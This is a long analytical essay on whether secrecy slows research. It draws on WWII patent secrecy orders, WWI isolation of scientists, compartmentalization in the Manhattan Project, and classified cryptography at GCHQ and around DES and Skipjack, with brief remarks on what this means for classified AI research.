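In the 1940s, patent examiners chose most citations by looking for similar inventions, and the inventor may never have read the cited patents. A citation from this period is therefore good evidence that two inventions are similar, which is enough for counting follow-on inventions, but poor evidence that one inventor learned from the other. De Rassenfosse and colleagues' comparison of patent texts also helps because it does not rely on citations.

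A harder problem is that inventors can keep inventing without applying for patents. Someone who has seen a colleague receive a secrecy order may keep the next idea as a trade secret. The Patent Office may also order the follow-on invention secret, which keeps it out of the count until that order ends. Either would look like a loss of invention even if people were inventing as much as before.

To test whether invention had really declined or firms were only avoiding the Patent Office, de Rassenfosse and colleagues compared citations from Defense Department contractors, who should know most about secrecy orders, with citations from everyone else. Citations from contractors fell by about 27 percent of their average, and citations from others by about 72 percent. They conclude that invention really declined, since the firms with the least reason to avoid the Patent Office showed the larger drop.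 Contractors could also have shown a smaller drop because they heard about some of the secret inventions through their defense work, in which case outsiders would still have suffered a real loss.

The counts also don't show what the missing inventors did instead. Some presumably worked on something else of equal value. If they moved to a neighboring line of research that served as a control, they raised its citation count, and the comparison overstates the loss. Gross notes that the technology classes with the most secrecy orders grew quickly before and after the war, which suggests total invention in those fields may not have suffered much. He doesn't think the question can be settled, because there is no comparable set of fields without secrecy.

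Finally, the 40 percent drop in follow-on inventions applies to one narrow line of research, not to a whole field. If inventors near a hidden invention produce at 60 percent of the normal rate, they need almost seven years to do four years' work. Estimating the delay for a whole field would require knowing how many such lines are blocked and how much each one matters, and patent citations do not contain that information. They also do not cover unpatented techniques, such as a team's habits for keeping a long training run stable.

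### Firms that received secrecy orders

Gross also examined whether recipients of secrecy orders kept patenting. He studied firms and other patent owners that had patented before 1940 and received at least one order. For each technology, he calculated the share of each owner's wartime applications that had become secret, then checked whether the owner applied for any patent in that technology after the war.

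Owners whose applications had all become secret were about 27 percentage points less likely to do so between 1946 and 1950 than owners with hardly any secret applications, after adjusting for their records in the early 1930s. The gap was still about 25 points in the late 1950s. The initial gap was 40 points among owners without OSRD contracts and 67 points among small owners, those with fewer than 20 prewar patents. Contractors showed no decline, and large owners showed a smaller one that could be due to chance.

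These firms may have switched from patents to trade secrets rather than invented less. Gross thinks most of the change was in research, because earlier work suggests that large firms would be more likely to make that switch, and here the small firms changed most. This inference is reasonable but indirect. He suggests the effect lasted so long because firms that had moved their staff and equipment to another field would have found it expensive to move back. The government's decision to continue secrecy orders in peacetime may also have discouraged a return.

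The orders also kept some products off the market. Gross searched five catalogs of the chemical company Du Pont, from 1938 to 1955–56, for 572 chemical terms that were new in wartime patents. Roughly 10 percent of the terms from patents that no one had reviewed for secrecy appeared in the catalogs. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, but by 1949 the difference was gone. The evidence covers only one company, and another manufacturer may have sold a substitute in the meantime, but the timing fits the orders well.

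These results come closer to showing harm from a firm's own secrecy, but the harm seems to have been largely commercial. A firm that could neither sell an invention nor stop others from copying it had little reason to continue. A government laboratory with an annual budget does not face that problem, but a private AI company might if the government classified its research and bought nothing from it. The contractors' experience is mildly encouraging for private companies, because firms with a government customer kept patenting in the affected fields.

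### Scientists cut off from foreign research

The First World War disrupted the exchange of scientific results between countries. Before 1914, a German chemistry journal, the *Zeitschrift für Analytische Chemie*, reached Harvard's library about 26 days after publication. In 1917 it took about 500 days, and in the early 1920s it still took about 100. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven from 1915 to 1918. After the war, scientists from the Allied countries boycotted those from Germany and its partners, officially ending the boycott only in 1926.

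Iaria and colleagues followed 8,734 scientists who held university posts by 1914 and counted the papers each published in 160 leading journals from 1905 to 1930. Since the First World War disrupted almost everyone's research, they compared scientists by how much their field in their country had relied on leading research from the enemy side. In American biochemistry, 32 percent of citations to leading research had been to work from enemy countries, mainly Germany, compared with 6 percent in American biology.

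The estimates imply that after 1914 the biochemists' output fell by 33 percent relative to the biologists', or 0.15 papers per person per year. The output of physicists in Italy, who had relied unusually heavily on enemy research, fell by 55 percent relative to a field that had drawn its leading research only from home. Scientists also became less likely to write papers good enough to earn a Nobel Prize nomination. For a field like American biochemistry, the estimated fall in that chance was as large as the prewar chance itself, which was only about one in a thousand per scientist per year.

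The decline in scientists' output depended on a very small part of the literature. Iaria and colleagues defined leading research in three ways, as the most-cited 1, 3 or 5 percent of papers. If a field had sent ten percentage points more of its citations to enemy papers in the top 1 percent, its scientists' yearly output fell by an extra 0.17 standard deviations. The extra decline was about half as large for the top 3 percent, at 0.08, and was 0.04 for the top 5 percent.

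Iaria and colleagues tested several other ways the war might explain some of this. The result holds when they control for war deaths, leave out chemists (many of whom worked on poison gas) or count only papers in journals from the scientist's own side. Scientists stopped citing new enemy research, presumably because they had not seen it. Hostility does not explain the change in citations, because they went on citing enemy research from before the war.

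The evidence has two weaknesses. First, scientists who had relied on research from friendly foreign countries also seem to have lost output, about half as much as those who had relied on enemy research, and the difference between the two groups is not statistically significant in the main estimate. Some of the decline may therefore come from a general disruption of foreign contact. Second, scientists who had relied on the enemy's leading research had not recovered by 1930, even though German journals were reaching Harvard almost on time again by 1927. Years of isolation could have done lasting damage, for instance by leaving younger scientists badly trained, but something else may also have contributed.

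The biochemists lost papers, conferences and conversation all at once, and the study cannot separate the effects, so the 33 percent figure does not estimate how much classification hinders a secret program. A cleared researcher keeps the papers and loses some of the conversation, so external secrecy alone should do less damage. An air gap that delays outside code by a few days is also a much milder obstacle than a journal arriving 16 months late.

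Compartmentalization more closely resembles the biochemists' loss of German journals. A researcher who may not see the next team's results is cut off from them just as completely, and in a secret program those results may be the most relevant in the world to her problem. Iaria and colleagues identified the top 1 percent of papers from citations that accumulated over the following century. An official who decides today who needs to know about a result doesn't have those citations, and could easily withhold one of the few results that matter most.

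### Output inside classified work

None of the three studies measures how productive researchers were inside a classified program. The closest evidence is Gross's count of how often owners of secret inventions cited their own secret patents in later ones. He found no sign that longer secrecy reduced these citations. He intended this as a check on his method, since owners already know their own inventions, but it is also what one would expect if secrecy orders block outsiders and mostly don't affect the owner's work on the invention. However, each patent received an average of only 0.27 citations from its owner, compared with 4.27 from others, so a moderate decline would be hard to detect.

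Many of the contractors' inventions were secret, but contractors could sometimes get permission to share them. The estimate for contractors rules out a loss as large as the 13 points that non-contractors suffered, but not a loss of up to about 6 points. This fits the idea that sharing within a trusted group prevents much of the damage from secrecy. However, contractors also had a paying customer throughout the war, and that income may have protected them as much as sharing did.

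## The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the best-known example of research that was both secret and fast. General Leslie Groves of the US Army took charge of it in September 1942, and the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki less than three years later. That speed is evidence against the view that secrecy cripples research. But some physicists on the project believed the security rules had delayed the bomb, and one of them estimated by how much.

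### Groves's rule and the exception at Los Alamos

Strict compartmentalization began before Groves arrived, when the National Defense Research Committee, a new civilian agency, took over the government's small uranium program in June 1940 and adopted security rules like those of the Army and Navy. Groves extended the policy to a project that included factories. According to the Nuclear Museum, many workers never learned that they were making a bomb. Seidel, in *Here's your damned organization chart*, a history of the early Los Alamos laboratory, writes that university physicists knew their own part of the work but nothing about operations elsewhere. Production workers at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the project separated uranium, and at Hanford, Washington, where it made plutonium, did not know what their product was for.

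Groves gave two reasons for compartmentalization in his memoir, *Now It Can Be Told* (1962). He called it the heart of security, and he thought it made the project more efficient because it made people "stick to their knitting". The project existed to produce a weapon, and he didn't want scientists spending time on whatever interested them.

Groves wanted the same policy inside Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs. Its scientific director, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, disagreed. In May 1943 the laboratory started a weekly technical colloquium for its staff members, an idea suggested by the theorist Hans Bethe. Groves objected that it was a major security hazard. Oppenheimer answered that people who understood the work would better understand why it had to stay secret. Groves gave in for the sake of morale and unity, but forbade discussion of other laboratories'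 work or of production schedules. According to Seidel, Oppenheimer also had a council of division and group leaders who exchanged information and passed it on to their staff.

The scientific staff at Los Alamos therefore worked under strong external secrecy and fairly weak internal secrecy, though internal secrecy between Los Alamos and the other sites stayed strong. According to Time's *Terribly More Terrible* (1945), Oppenheimer accepted after the war that some enforced secrecy was necessary, while calling scientists' gossip "the lifeblood of physics".

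### Condon's resignation

Edward Condon, a physicist from Westinghouse, came to Los Alamos as Oppenheimer's deputy and resigned within six weeks, on April 26, 1943. He told Oppenheimer that compartmentalization meant attempting "an extremely difficult job with three hands tied behind your back". Seidel explains that Condon expected the rules to prevent effective contact with the rest of the project. According to the encyclopedia entry *Edward Condon*, the rules had already caused a quarrel when Groves objected to Oppenheimer discussing the work with Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago. In his resignation letter, Condon also said he would be more useful at Westinghouse and that the security measures would leave him depressed and ineffective.

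Twenty-five years later, in an interview that the American Institute of Physics published as *Edward Condon* (1968), Condon gave a longer list of reasons for leaving and could not say which had been decisive. The laboratory had almost no water and only a diesel generator for power. Groves wanted the scientists to become Army officers. Condon had heard that nobody inside the fence could leave until six months after the war, and his daughter needed a high school, which Los Alamos lacked. Westinghouse also wanted him back for its radar work.

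One complaint on the list does describe a delay. Scientists could not contact suppliers directly and had to send orders by teletype to a purchasing officer in Los Angeles, which slowed deliveries. Condon did not say by how much. He also left before the colloquium began, so he never saw how the laboratory worked once its staff could discuss their work with each other. He had wrongly doubted that anyone would manage to build a bomb there.

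Condon later saw security slow the work in a different way at Berkeley, where physicists were developing giant magnetic machines to separate uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that a bomb needs, from the common uranium-238. Security officials distrusted Rossi Lomanitz, a young theorist who had done most of the work on shaping the magnetic fields, and had him drafted into the Army. He had kept the theory largely in his head, so Condon had to reconstruct it from loose notes and calculations on the backs of envelopes. The project lost time because it removed a person on whom the work depended, not because of compartmentalization. A modern program that withdraws a clearance could lose time the same way.

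### Szilard's eighteen months

Leo Szilard, the physicist who had urged colleagues to withhold their papers before the war, told a Senate committee on December 10, 1945, that compartmentalization had delayed the bomb by eighteen months. Szilard explained that scientists in separate compartments could not connect related facts, according to *Army, Navy Shape Bomb Test at Sea*, Leviero's New York Times report on the hearing. An Associated Press report from the same day records that when a senator asked how long the delay was, Szilard said the bomb could have been ready "about the spring of 1944 according to my best guess".

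Szilard had set out his reasoning during the war in *Proposed Conversation with Bush* (1944), his notes for a talk with Vannevar Bush, who directed the government's wartime research. According to these notes, the authorities prohibited the free exchange of views between uranium groups from the fall of 1940. Szilard and Enrico Fermi were studying fission, the splitting of the uranium nucleus, at Columbia University, where Harold Urey was studying how to separate uranium-235. Szilard and Fermi had made the relevant nuclear measurements but had too little contact with Urey, and they failed to realize that separated uranium-235 would make a bomb of small weight. A few British physicists, who were free to discuss both subjects with each other, did realize it, and their government told Washington in mid-1941.

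This is better evidence than most complaints about secrecy because it includes a comparison. The British group also kept its work from outsiders, but its members could talk to one another, and they reached the answer first. Szilard told the senators that if the Americans had reached it in the fall of 1940, they would most likely have had bombs before the invasion of Europe.

But Szilard's chronology does not support the full eighteen months. About nine months passed between his starting point, the fall of 1940, and the British message. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, writes that Lyman Briggs, the head of the American program, then filed the British report away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British program, had to fly over to find out why nobody had replied. The all-out American effort began in December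 1941, about fourteen months after Szilard's starting point. Briggs's neglect accounts for part of that time, but it did more harm because of secrecy, since the physicists could have read an openly published report without him.

The ban on talking may not even explain the first nine months. *The Manhattan Project*, the Department of Energy's official history (Gosling 2010), says that American physicists learned of fission in January 1939. By March 1940, a Columbia team and a colleague in Minnesota had shown that uranium-235 was the isotope that slow neutrons split. For about six months afterward, the Columbia physicists had much of the necessary information and could still discuss it freely, but they did not think of the light bomb. Ord thinks that the Germans probably missed it too. The idea seems to have been easy to overlook, and more conversation would have made it more likely, but not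 certain, that somebody would think of it.

Groves was also not responsible for this episode, which ended a year before he took command. According to the Associated Press report, Szilard blamed Army officers for telling scientists to work only on their own parts and not to discuss results with others. That may be accurate for later years, but the example behind his estimate comes from the civilian period.

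Szilard also thought that compartmentalization had prevented the invention of better ways to separate uranium, though he admitted that nobody could say which ones. The later history of the centrifuge, which separates the two forms of uranium by spinning them as a gas, partly supports him. Ord reports that American researchers abandoned it during the war, and that small teams later made it work with fairly minor changes. It was then about 50 times more efficient than the other methods. But Ord attributes the wartime failure to teams committing too early to one basic design, which can also happen in an open laboratory.

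Szilard's notes give the length of two other delays. The Army chose an engineering firm that the Chicago scientists considered unsuitable, and officials took four months to agree with them. A committee then moved an experimental reactor from Chicago to Tennessee, which delayed the work by five months. Szilard blamed both delays on officials who gave authority to people without direct knowledge of the problems. He may have been right, but ignoring experts is different from forbidding them to talk, so the nine months cannot simply be attributed to secrecy.

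In one of his examples, though, working separately seems to have helped the Canadian scientists. He told the senators that security rules had stopped their American colleagues from discussing plutonium production with them, and that the Canadians went on to develop a better process.

Szilard knew the project from its beginnings, and his own campaign for secrecy before the war suggests that he had no general objection to it. But he had reason to resent Groves. OSTI's *Leo Szilard* recounts that in 1943 Groves insisted on continuing to watch him, although security officials had found nothing and recommended stopping. He also testified during a political fight. *The Manhattan Project*, a history on the Atomic Archive website, says that many project scientists opposed a bill that they thought would keep nuclear research under military control.

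His forecasts from the same period were too pessimistic. In February 1944 he gave the Hanford reactors hardly more than an even chance of running for a reasonable time, and he doubted that the largest uranium separation plant would work at all. Both succeeded. His estimate of eighteen months is best read as a guess by a well-informed critic. He can tie at most about nine of those months to a specific ban on talking.

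### Groves's defense

Groves had a good security argument for compartmentalization. The physicist Klaus Fuchs, who joined Los Alamos with the British team, gave the Soviet Union information about the bomb. Los Alamos was the one laboratory where Groves had relaxed compartmentalization, and stricter rules there would probably have left Fuchs with less to pass on.

The claim about efficiency is harder to assess. Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, observes that histories of the project had made much of the scientists' brilliance. In Goldberg's view, Groves understood that their work was crucial but only one of many critical components. If the project was waiting for a factory, a rule that set a physicist back two weeks might not have delayed the bomb at all. But a scientific mistake that went into the design of a factory could be very expensive.

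Szilard describes how such a mistake could happen. The Chicago scientists had developed the reactor design, but the chemical company du Pont was building the plant at Hanford. If someone asked the scientists what distance between reactors would be safe and told them nothing else, they would assume the worst and answer ten miles. Szilard thought they would give a better answer if they saw the whole problem, because they would weigh safety against the time, labor and materials that such distances required. The site needed 180 miles of roads and 160 miles of railroad.

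He asked for 10 to 20 percent of the scientific staff to be free to pursue lines of research they considered essential, and accepted directives for much of the rest. Groves might have regarded even that as a distraction in wartime. Neither man could test his view, and both had a personal stake in the system they were judging.

### Feynman's stories

The physicist Richard Feynman told two of the most repeated stories about compartmentalization in *Los Alamos from Below*, a 1975 lecture. He was in a position to know because he was among the first group leaders in theoretical physics, according to Seidel.

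The first concerns a group of young Army recruits who ran calculations on IBM punched-card machines. Nobody had told them what the numbers meant. Oppenheimer got permission from the security officers, and Feynman gave the group a talk about the bomb. The recruits became excited, worked at night, and invented better ways to do the calculations. Feynman says they completed three problems in the nine months before the talk and nine in the three months after it. That is nine times as fast, which he rounds up to nearly ten.

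The arithmetic is right, but the lifting of secrecy wasn't the only change. Feynman had just taken over from a manager who had become absorbed in playing with the machines and had stopped supervising the work. The group also learned to run two or three problems through the machines at once, using cards of different colors. Feynman credits the recruits' new understanding with many of the improvements, so knowing the purpose may have led to some of the other changes. Still, we can't credit the whole ninefold speedup to lifting secrecy alone. We also don't know whether the later problems were as difficult as the earlier ones.

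The second story is about safety at Oak Ridge. Emilio Segrè, a Los Alamos physicist, visited the plant and saw workers wheeling around a large container of uranium solution. He asked whether they would handle the purified material the same way, and they said they would. The Army had worked out how much purified uranium a bomb required and knew the plant would never have that much. But the plant's staff did not know that water slows neutrons, which allows a much smaller amount to start a chain reaction and release deadly radiation. Feynman inspected the storage rooms and explained the danger to them, and they redesigned the plant.

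Feynman first says that the amount of uranium needed in water is less than a tenth of the amount needed without it, then corrects himself to a hundredth. A bare sphere of highly enriched uranium metal needs roughly 50 kilograms to sustain a chain reaction, while a solution surrounded by water needs a little under one kilogram. The true ratio is around a sixtieth, so his correction was in the right direction. The story is mainly about accident risk, but it also bears on speed because a serious accident could have halted production.

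A memoir can establish that something like what it describes probably happened and explain how the participants understood it. It is a poor source for a ratio, particularly when it is an entertaining lecture given thirty years after the events. Condon's interview shows how wrong memory can be. For about twenty years he remembered writing the laboratory's first report, an introduction to bomb physics for new arrivals. When he obtained a declassified copy in 1964, he found that he had only written up another physicist's lectures.

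### Why the project was fast

The project had several advantages unrelated to its security rules, most obviously money. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the government's 1945 account, records a first transfer of $6,000 in a memorandum from February 1940. The table gives later figures from Ord.

| Item | Figure |
|---|---|
| Spending in the first three years | $15 million |
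| Spending in the last three years | $1.8 billion |
| Workforce at its peak | one American in 1,000 |
| Share of the budget spent on separating uranium | about 60% |
| Share spent on the gaseous diffusion plant, the largest separation method | 27%, of which 89% was for construction |
| Share spent on magnetic separation | 25% |

At the time, one in 1,000 Americans was between 130,000 and 140,000 people. Spending on the project averaged $600 million a year over its last three years, or about 1/330 of a roughly $200 billion economy. Ord's statement that the project used about 1/2,000 of GDP at its peak therefore looks like a mistake.

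Few countries could have turned that money into factories during a war. Gosling explains that Britain contributed important theory but lacked the resources for a full program while it was fighting for survival. Japan ran short of materials, Germany never settled on a coherent strategy, and German troops occupied France in June 1940. The United States had large companies to build the plants and an ocean on either side. After December 1941, the government also supported the project, fearing that Germany would get the bomb first.

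Of the five powers that Ord compares, only the Americans succeeded in building the bomb during the war. Differences in resources and political commitment explain this much better than secrecy can, because all five pursued the bomb in secret.

The project also started from a large body of published physics. The German chemist Otto Hahn published the discovery of fission almost immediately, and Niels Bohr brought the news to a conference in Washington in January 1939. That April, French physicists published a measurement showing that fission released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. Groves's scientists could build on these results and on decades of earlier work on the atom, so they didn't have to discover any of it in secret.

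They were also an unusually strong group. Refugees from Europe, including Fermi, Bethe and Szilard, worked alongside leading American physicists, and British scientists joined after Churchill and Roosevelt agreed to renew cooperation in 1943. War made recruitment easier than it would be for most secret programs, because academic physicists were eager to help. Even so, Condon thought that Los Alamos had trouble finding people because so many had already committed to radar.

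Finally, the project paid for several approaches at once, developing both a uranium bomb and a plutonium bomb and trying several methods of separating uranium. Ord estimates that the uranium route cost about three times as much as the plutonium route and produced fewer bombs, yet the project finished the first bomb of each type within three days of the other. Someone who knew in advance that both would work could have saved most of the money. Without that knowledge, having a second route protected the schedule in case one failed, as compartmentalization might have caused it to. Secrecy may therefore have led to some extra spending where it would otherwise have caused delay.

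The Manhattan Project shows that research kept secret from outsiders can still be fast. This evidence applies best to programs like Los Alamos, where the scientific staff could talk to one another and started from openly published results. It applies less well to programs that divide their central laboratory into compartments, which Oppenheimer avoided doing. Nobody ran a second Manhattan Project with fewer compartments between the sites, so we can't tell how much sooner, if at all, it would have finished.

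## Classified cryptography in Britain and the United States

Secret researchers led open ones most clearly in cryptography, the making and breaking of codes. Mathematicians at Britain's Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), an intelligence agency, worked out how to encrypt messages without a shared secret key several years before anyone published the idea. An IBM team advised by the US National Security Agency (NSA) knew of a powerful attack on ciphers about 16 years before academics described it. Secrecy did not stop these researchers from doing good work, but their leads don't show that it made them faster.

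### Encryption without a shared secret

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, the setting that locks and unlocks the message. James Ellis wrote in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, which GCHQ released in December 1997, that distributing and guarding enormous quantities of keys was a problem for armed forces in the 1960s. But everyone, including Ellis, thought it obvious that the sender and recipient needed to share some secret beforehand.

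Ellis, who worked in GCHQ's communications security group, changed his mind after reading a 1944 Bell Telephone report on secret phone calls. In that scheme, the person receiving the call adds noise to the line. An eavesdropper hears only noise, but the recipient knows what he added and can subtract it. He needs no key because he takes part in the scrambling.

Singh explains the idea with padlocks in *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography*. Bob leaves unlocked padlocks at post offices and keeps the only key. Alice puts her message in a box and snaps one of his padlocks shut. Anyone can lock a box this way, but only Bob can open it, and he never has to send anybody a key.

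Ellis asked himself in bed one night whether ordinary encryption could work like this, and had a proof within minutes. He imagined three gigantic look-up tables that anyone may own, including the enemy. The recipient picks a random number k, looks it up in the first table and sends the result, x. The sender looks up x and the message in the second table and sends back the entry, z. The recipient uses the third table to turn z and k back into the message. If the tables are large and random enough, an interceptor who sees x and z cannot work out k. Nobody could build such tables, but the proof showed that such encryption was possible in principle. Ellis circulated it inside the agency in January 1970.

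GCHQ then needed a calculation that was easy to do and hard to undo. *The Growth and Development of Public Key Cryptography* (Cocks, 2008) lists several studies by mathematicians and engineers between 1970 and 1973, none of which produced useful results. Clifford Cocks then solved the problem in one night. According to Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, he had abandoned a doctorate in number theory and had been at GCHQ for less than six weeks when a mentor described the problem to him. He thought of multiplying two large prime numbers, because multiplying them is easy but finding them from their product is very hard.

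Cocks (1973), in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*, set out the method in a few paragraphs. It works like this, with numbers far too small to be safe:

1. The recipient picks the primes 5 and 7 and openly sends their product, 35.
2. The sender's message is the number 3. She raises it to the 35th power, divides by 35 and sends the remainder, which is 12.
3. The recipient uses his two primes to calculate two decoding powers, 5 and 3. He finds that 12⁵ leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and that 12³ leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. The only number below 35 that fits both results is 3, so that is the message.

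An eavesdropper sees only 35 and 12. She could easily factor 35, but nobody has published a fast way for ordinary computers to factor a product hundreds of digits long.

A colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a different method about two months later and a simpler one by the autumn of 1974. In the simpler method, two people openly agree on a base x and a number q. In every calculation, they keep only the remainder after dividing by q. One person picks a secret number a and sends xᵃ, and the other picks a secret number b and sends xᵇ. Each then raises the number they received to the power of their own secret number, so both get xᵃᵇ and can use it as an ordinary key.

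Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, whose research was unclassified, presented the general idea at a conference in June 1976 and published Williamson's simpler method that November. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT followed in April 1977 with a method now called RSA. Ellis describes Cocks's version as a special case of RSA.

| Discovery | In secret | In the open | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
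| Encryption without a shared secret key is possible | January 1970 | June 1976 | over 6 years |
| A working method based on multiplying primes | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3 years 4 months |
| The simpler way to agree on a key | Autumn 1974 | November 1976 | about 2 years |

### Slower from idea to method

GCHQ was first each time, but it took almost four years to get from Ellis's proof to Cocks's method. The open researchers took about ten months for the same step if we count from the June 1976 conference, or fifteen if we count from January 1976, the date Cocks gives for Diffie and Hellman's first paper. Starting later gave them better computers and more published theory, and luck could explain the difference in a single case. Still, this is a rare case in which secret and open researchers worked on the same problem and we can date the progress of both.

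The delay at GCHQ seems to have come from how long the problem took to reach someone with the right background. If Ellis had published in 1970, any number theorist in the world could have tried it. Internal secrecy does not seem to have caused the delay, since several groups inside GCHQ had already studied the problem. Cocks told Chalkdust that some of them thought the idea was "crazy". He thinks it helped that he hadn't realized how many people had failed, which slightly supports not telling newcomers about earlier attempts.

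Williamson also waited almost two years to write up his simpler method. He wrote in *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption* (1976) that this was partly because he had come to doubt the whole theory. A university researcher with the same doubts would have had more reason to publish quickly, because of the race for priority that Dasgupta and David described.

The insiders also underestimated their rivals. *Non-Secret Encryption*, an article by Bomgardner from the NSA's history center, describes a classified paper of July 1976 in which Ellis judged that Diffie and Hellman had little idea how to make their concept work. Diffie and Hellman found a method about a month later. By October an NSA official had written a memorandum with the subject line "Non-Secret Encryption: A Non-Secret".

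We know about GCHQ's lead because it eventually released the papers. Secret agencies may have had other leads they never disclosed, or fallen behind without saying so. Admiral Bobby Inman, a director of the NSA, claimed his agency had discovered public-key methods in the early 1970s, but Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* notes that nobody ever substantiated this.

### Why GCHQ did not use it

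The main obstacle was cost. Ellis had wanted to save money on distributing keys, but GCHQ concluded that the new methods would need special hardware and still be very slow. Cocks thinks this conclusion was correct at the time. In *Front doors and strong locks*, a speech he gave as GCHQ's director, Hannigan (2016) also blames the cost of processing.

Williamson was a little more hopeful. He estimated that a minicomputer would take about five minutes to produce 1,600 bits of key, enough to encrypt roughly 200 characters if each bit of key covers one bit of text. He thought the method could easily reach the speed of a telegraph with special hardware. He was more worried that he couldn't prove it was secure.

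GCHQ was also concerned about authentication. Someone who receives a public key needs to know whose it is, since an enemy could send his own key and read the replies. According to Cocks, Ellis learned how to solve this from Diffie and Hellman's first paper. It proposed digital signatures, in which the owner of a private key uses it to mark a message and anyone can check the mark with the public key. This is the best evidence in the GCHQ case that secrecy slowed the secret program itself, because the solution came from outside researchers who were not allowed to know about GCHQ's invention.

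Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, argues that digital signatures never occurred to the British because armies are hierarchies, in which soldiers rarely need to exchange messages with strangers. That seems plausible. But he also claims that the British did not see their discovery as a solution to key management, which can't be right, because key management was the problem Ellis started from.

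The open field did not put the idea to use quickly either. Cocks dates the first experimental hardware to about 1980 and the first commercial products to about 1985. GCHQ therefore probably lost little by shelving the invention in 1974. Businesses and, later, internet users found far more uses for it than a military agency would have, and a GCHQ monopoly would have kept it from them. According to *So who invented public key encryption?* (2019), Ellis told Diffie, "you people made much more of it than we did".

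Ellis and Diffie met in Cheltenham in 1982, after Ellis had put Diffie off several times and consulted both GCHQ and the NSA. Ellis denied being a cryptographer. Bomgardner writes that Ellis learned something and gave away practically nothing. This was good for security, but two people who had thought hard about the same problem could have had a much more productive conversation.

### Differential cryptanalysis and the Data Encryption Standard

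The American case is about breaking ciphers rather than making them. In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM to protect the messages between its cash machines and its central computer. The IBM team's design became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977. The government published the cipher in full, but not the reasons behind its design. Coppersmith (1994), one of the designers, explained them in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*.

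DES scrambles a block of 64 bits in 16 rounds. In each round it combines part of the message with part of the secret key by exclusive-or, an operation that gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. It then passes the result through eight small tables called S-boxes, which each replace six bits with four.

An attacker who follows a single message through these rounds soon loses track of it, because the unknown key changes it every time. Differential cryptanalysis avoids this problem by following the difference between two messages. For example, the bits 1010 and 0110 differ in the first two places, so their difference is 1100. Combining each with the key 0011 gives 1001 and 0101, whose difference is still 1100 because the key cancels out.

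The S-boxes change the difference, but not evenly. If they were perfectly even, the 32 pairs of inputs with a given difference would produce each of the 16 possible output differences twice. In one case that Coppersmith describes, eight of the 32 pairs produce the same output difference. An attacker can therefore predict how a difference is likely to pass through the cipher. He has the target machine encrypt many pairs of messages, looks for pairs whose encrypted versions differ in the predicted way, and uses those to work out bits of the key.

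The IBM team knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and chose the S-boxes so that any pattern of differences the attack relied on would be unlikely to survive. The attacker's best pattern survives two rounds with a probability of 35 in 8,192, or about 1 in 234. The attack needs it to survive twelve rounds, or six two-round steps in a row, and the chance of that is about 1 in 160 trillion. Biham and Shamir's published attack on DES accordingly needs about 160 trillion chosen messages. Coppersmith considers this infeasible because the attacker must get a machine that holds the secret key to encrypt them all.

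After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept the technique secret because it worked against many ciphers and gave the United States an advantage over other countries. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir began investigating it in 1988, and Sean Murphy published it in 1990. In the meantime, the Japanese company NTT had published a cipher called FEAL, whose designers had no public account of the technique to help them guard against it. Outsiders developed some of the first published versions of the technique by breaking FEAL.

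Secrecy protected this lead for about 16 years, but Coppersmith doesn't suggest that secrecy helped anyone discover the attack. A company's researchers knew the attack while working on a bank's problem, and he doesn't say whether the NSA already knew it. The silence also harmed the designers, because many people suspected that DES contained a hidden weakness.

The designers were less well prepared for linear cryptanalysis, a related attack that Mitsuru Matsui developed shortly before Coppersmith wrote. It needs less text than the differential attack, and the attacker does not have to choose the messages. One of IBM's design rules happened to help against it. A stronger version of the rule would have helped more, but as far as Coppersmith remembered, the team's criteria did not include one. So only a few years after differential cryptanalysis became public, researchers working in the open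 found an attack that the IBM team seems not to have fully anticipated.

### Skipjack and outside scrutiny

The NSA designed the Skipjack cipher for the Clipper chip, a tamper-resistant encryption chip, and kept its structure classified from 1993 until June 24, 1998. The next day, five researchers at two Israeli institutes released their first observations. *Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-4XOR* (Biham, Biryukov and colleagues, 1998) describes this work as several hours of analysis. The team could work so fast because researchers had spent much of the previous decade publishing attacks of this kind.

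Within about a week, researchers had broken a slightly altered version of Skipjack. *Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-3XOR in 2^20 time using 2^9 chosen plaintexts* (1998) describes an attack on the cipher with three of its 320 exclusive-or operations removed. The attack needs only about 500 chosen messages and about a million steps.

*Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials* (Biham, Biryukov and Shamir, 2005) gives the full account of a stronger result from 1999. The attacker looks for a difference that can never occur, rather than a likely one, and rules out any guess at the key that would produce it. With this method, they could recover the key of a version with 31 of the 32 rounds faster than by trying every key, but the attack still took an enormous amount of work and did not break the full cipher.

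NSA's internal reviewers had therefore approved a cipher that survived its first serious public examination with only one round to spare. They may have known exactly how many rounds it needed, or been lucky. According to the encyclopedia article *Impossible differential cryptanalysis*, Schneier suspected that the NSA had not known about impossible differentials, but this was speculation. The government had let five outside experts review the classified design in 1993, but other outsiders had to wait five years to judge the cipher. They then learned a great deal about its safety margin within a year. If the reviewers had missed a serious mistake in Skipjack, its users would have relied on a flawed cipher for those five years.

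### Conditions that suited secret mathematics

Cocks recalls that in the early 1970s hardly anyone outside government worked on cryptography professionally. Academics caught up quickly once they entered the field, and in 1979 the NSA mathematician Robert Kibler predicted that outsiders would erode the agency's technical advantage. Cocks could not keep up with all the open research, and learned of RSA only when he read about it in *Scientific American*. As chief mathematician, he later helped set up the Heilbronn Institute in Bristol, where academics spend half their time on projects that GCHQ directs.

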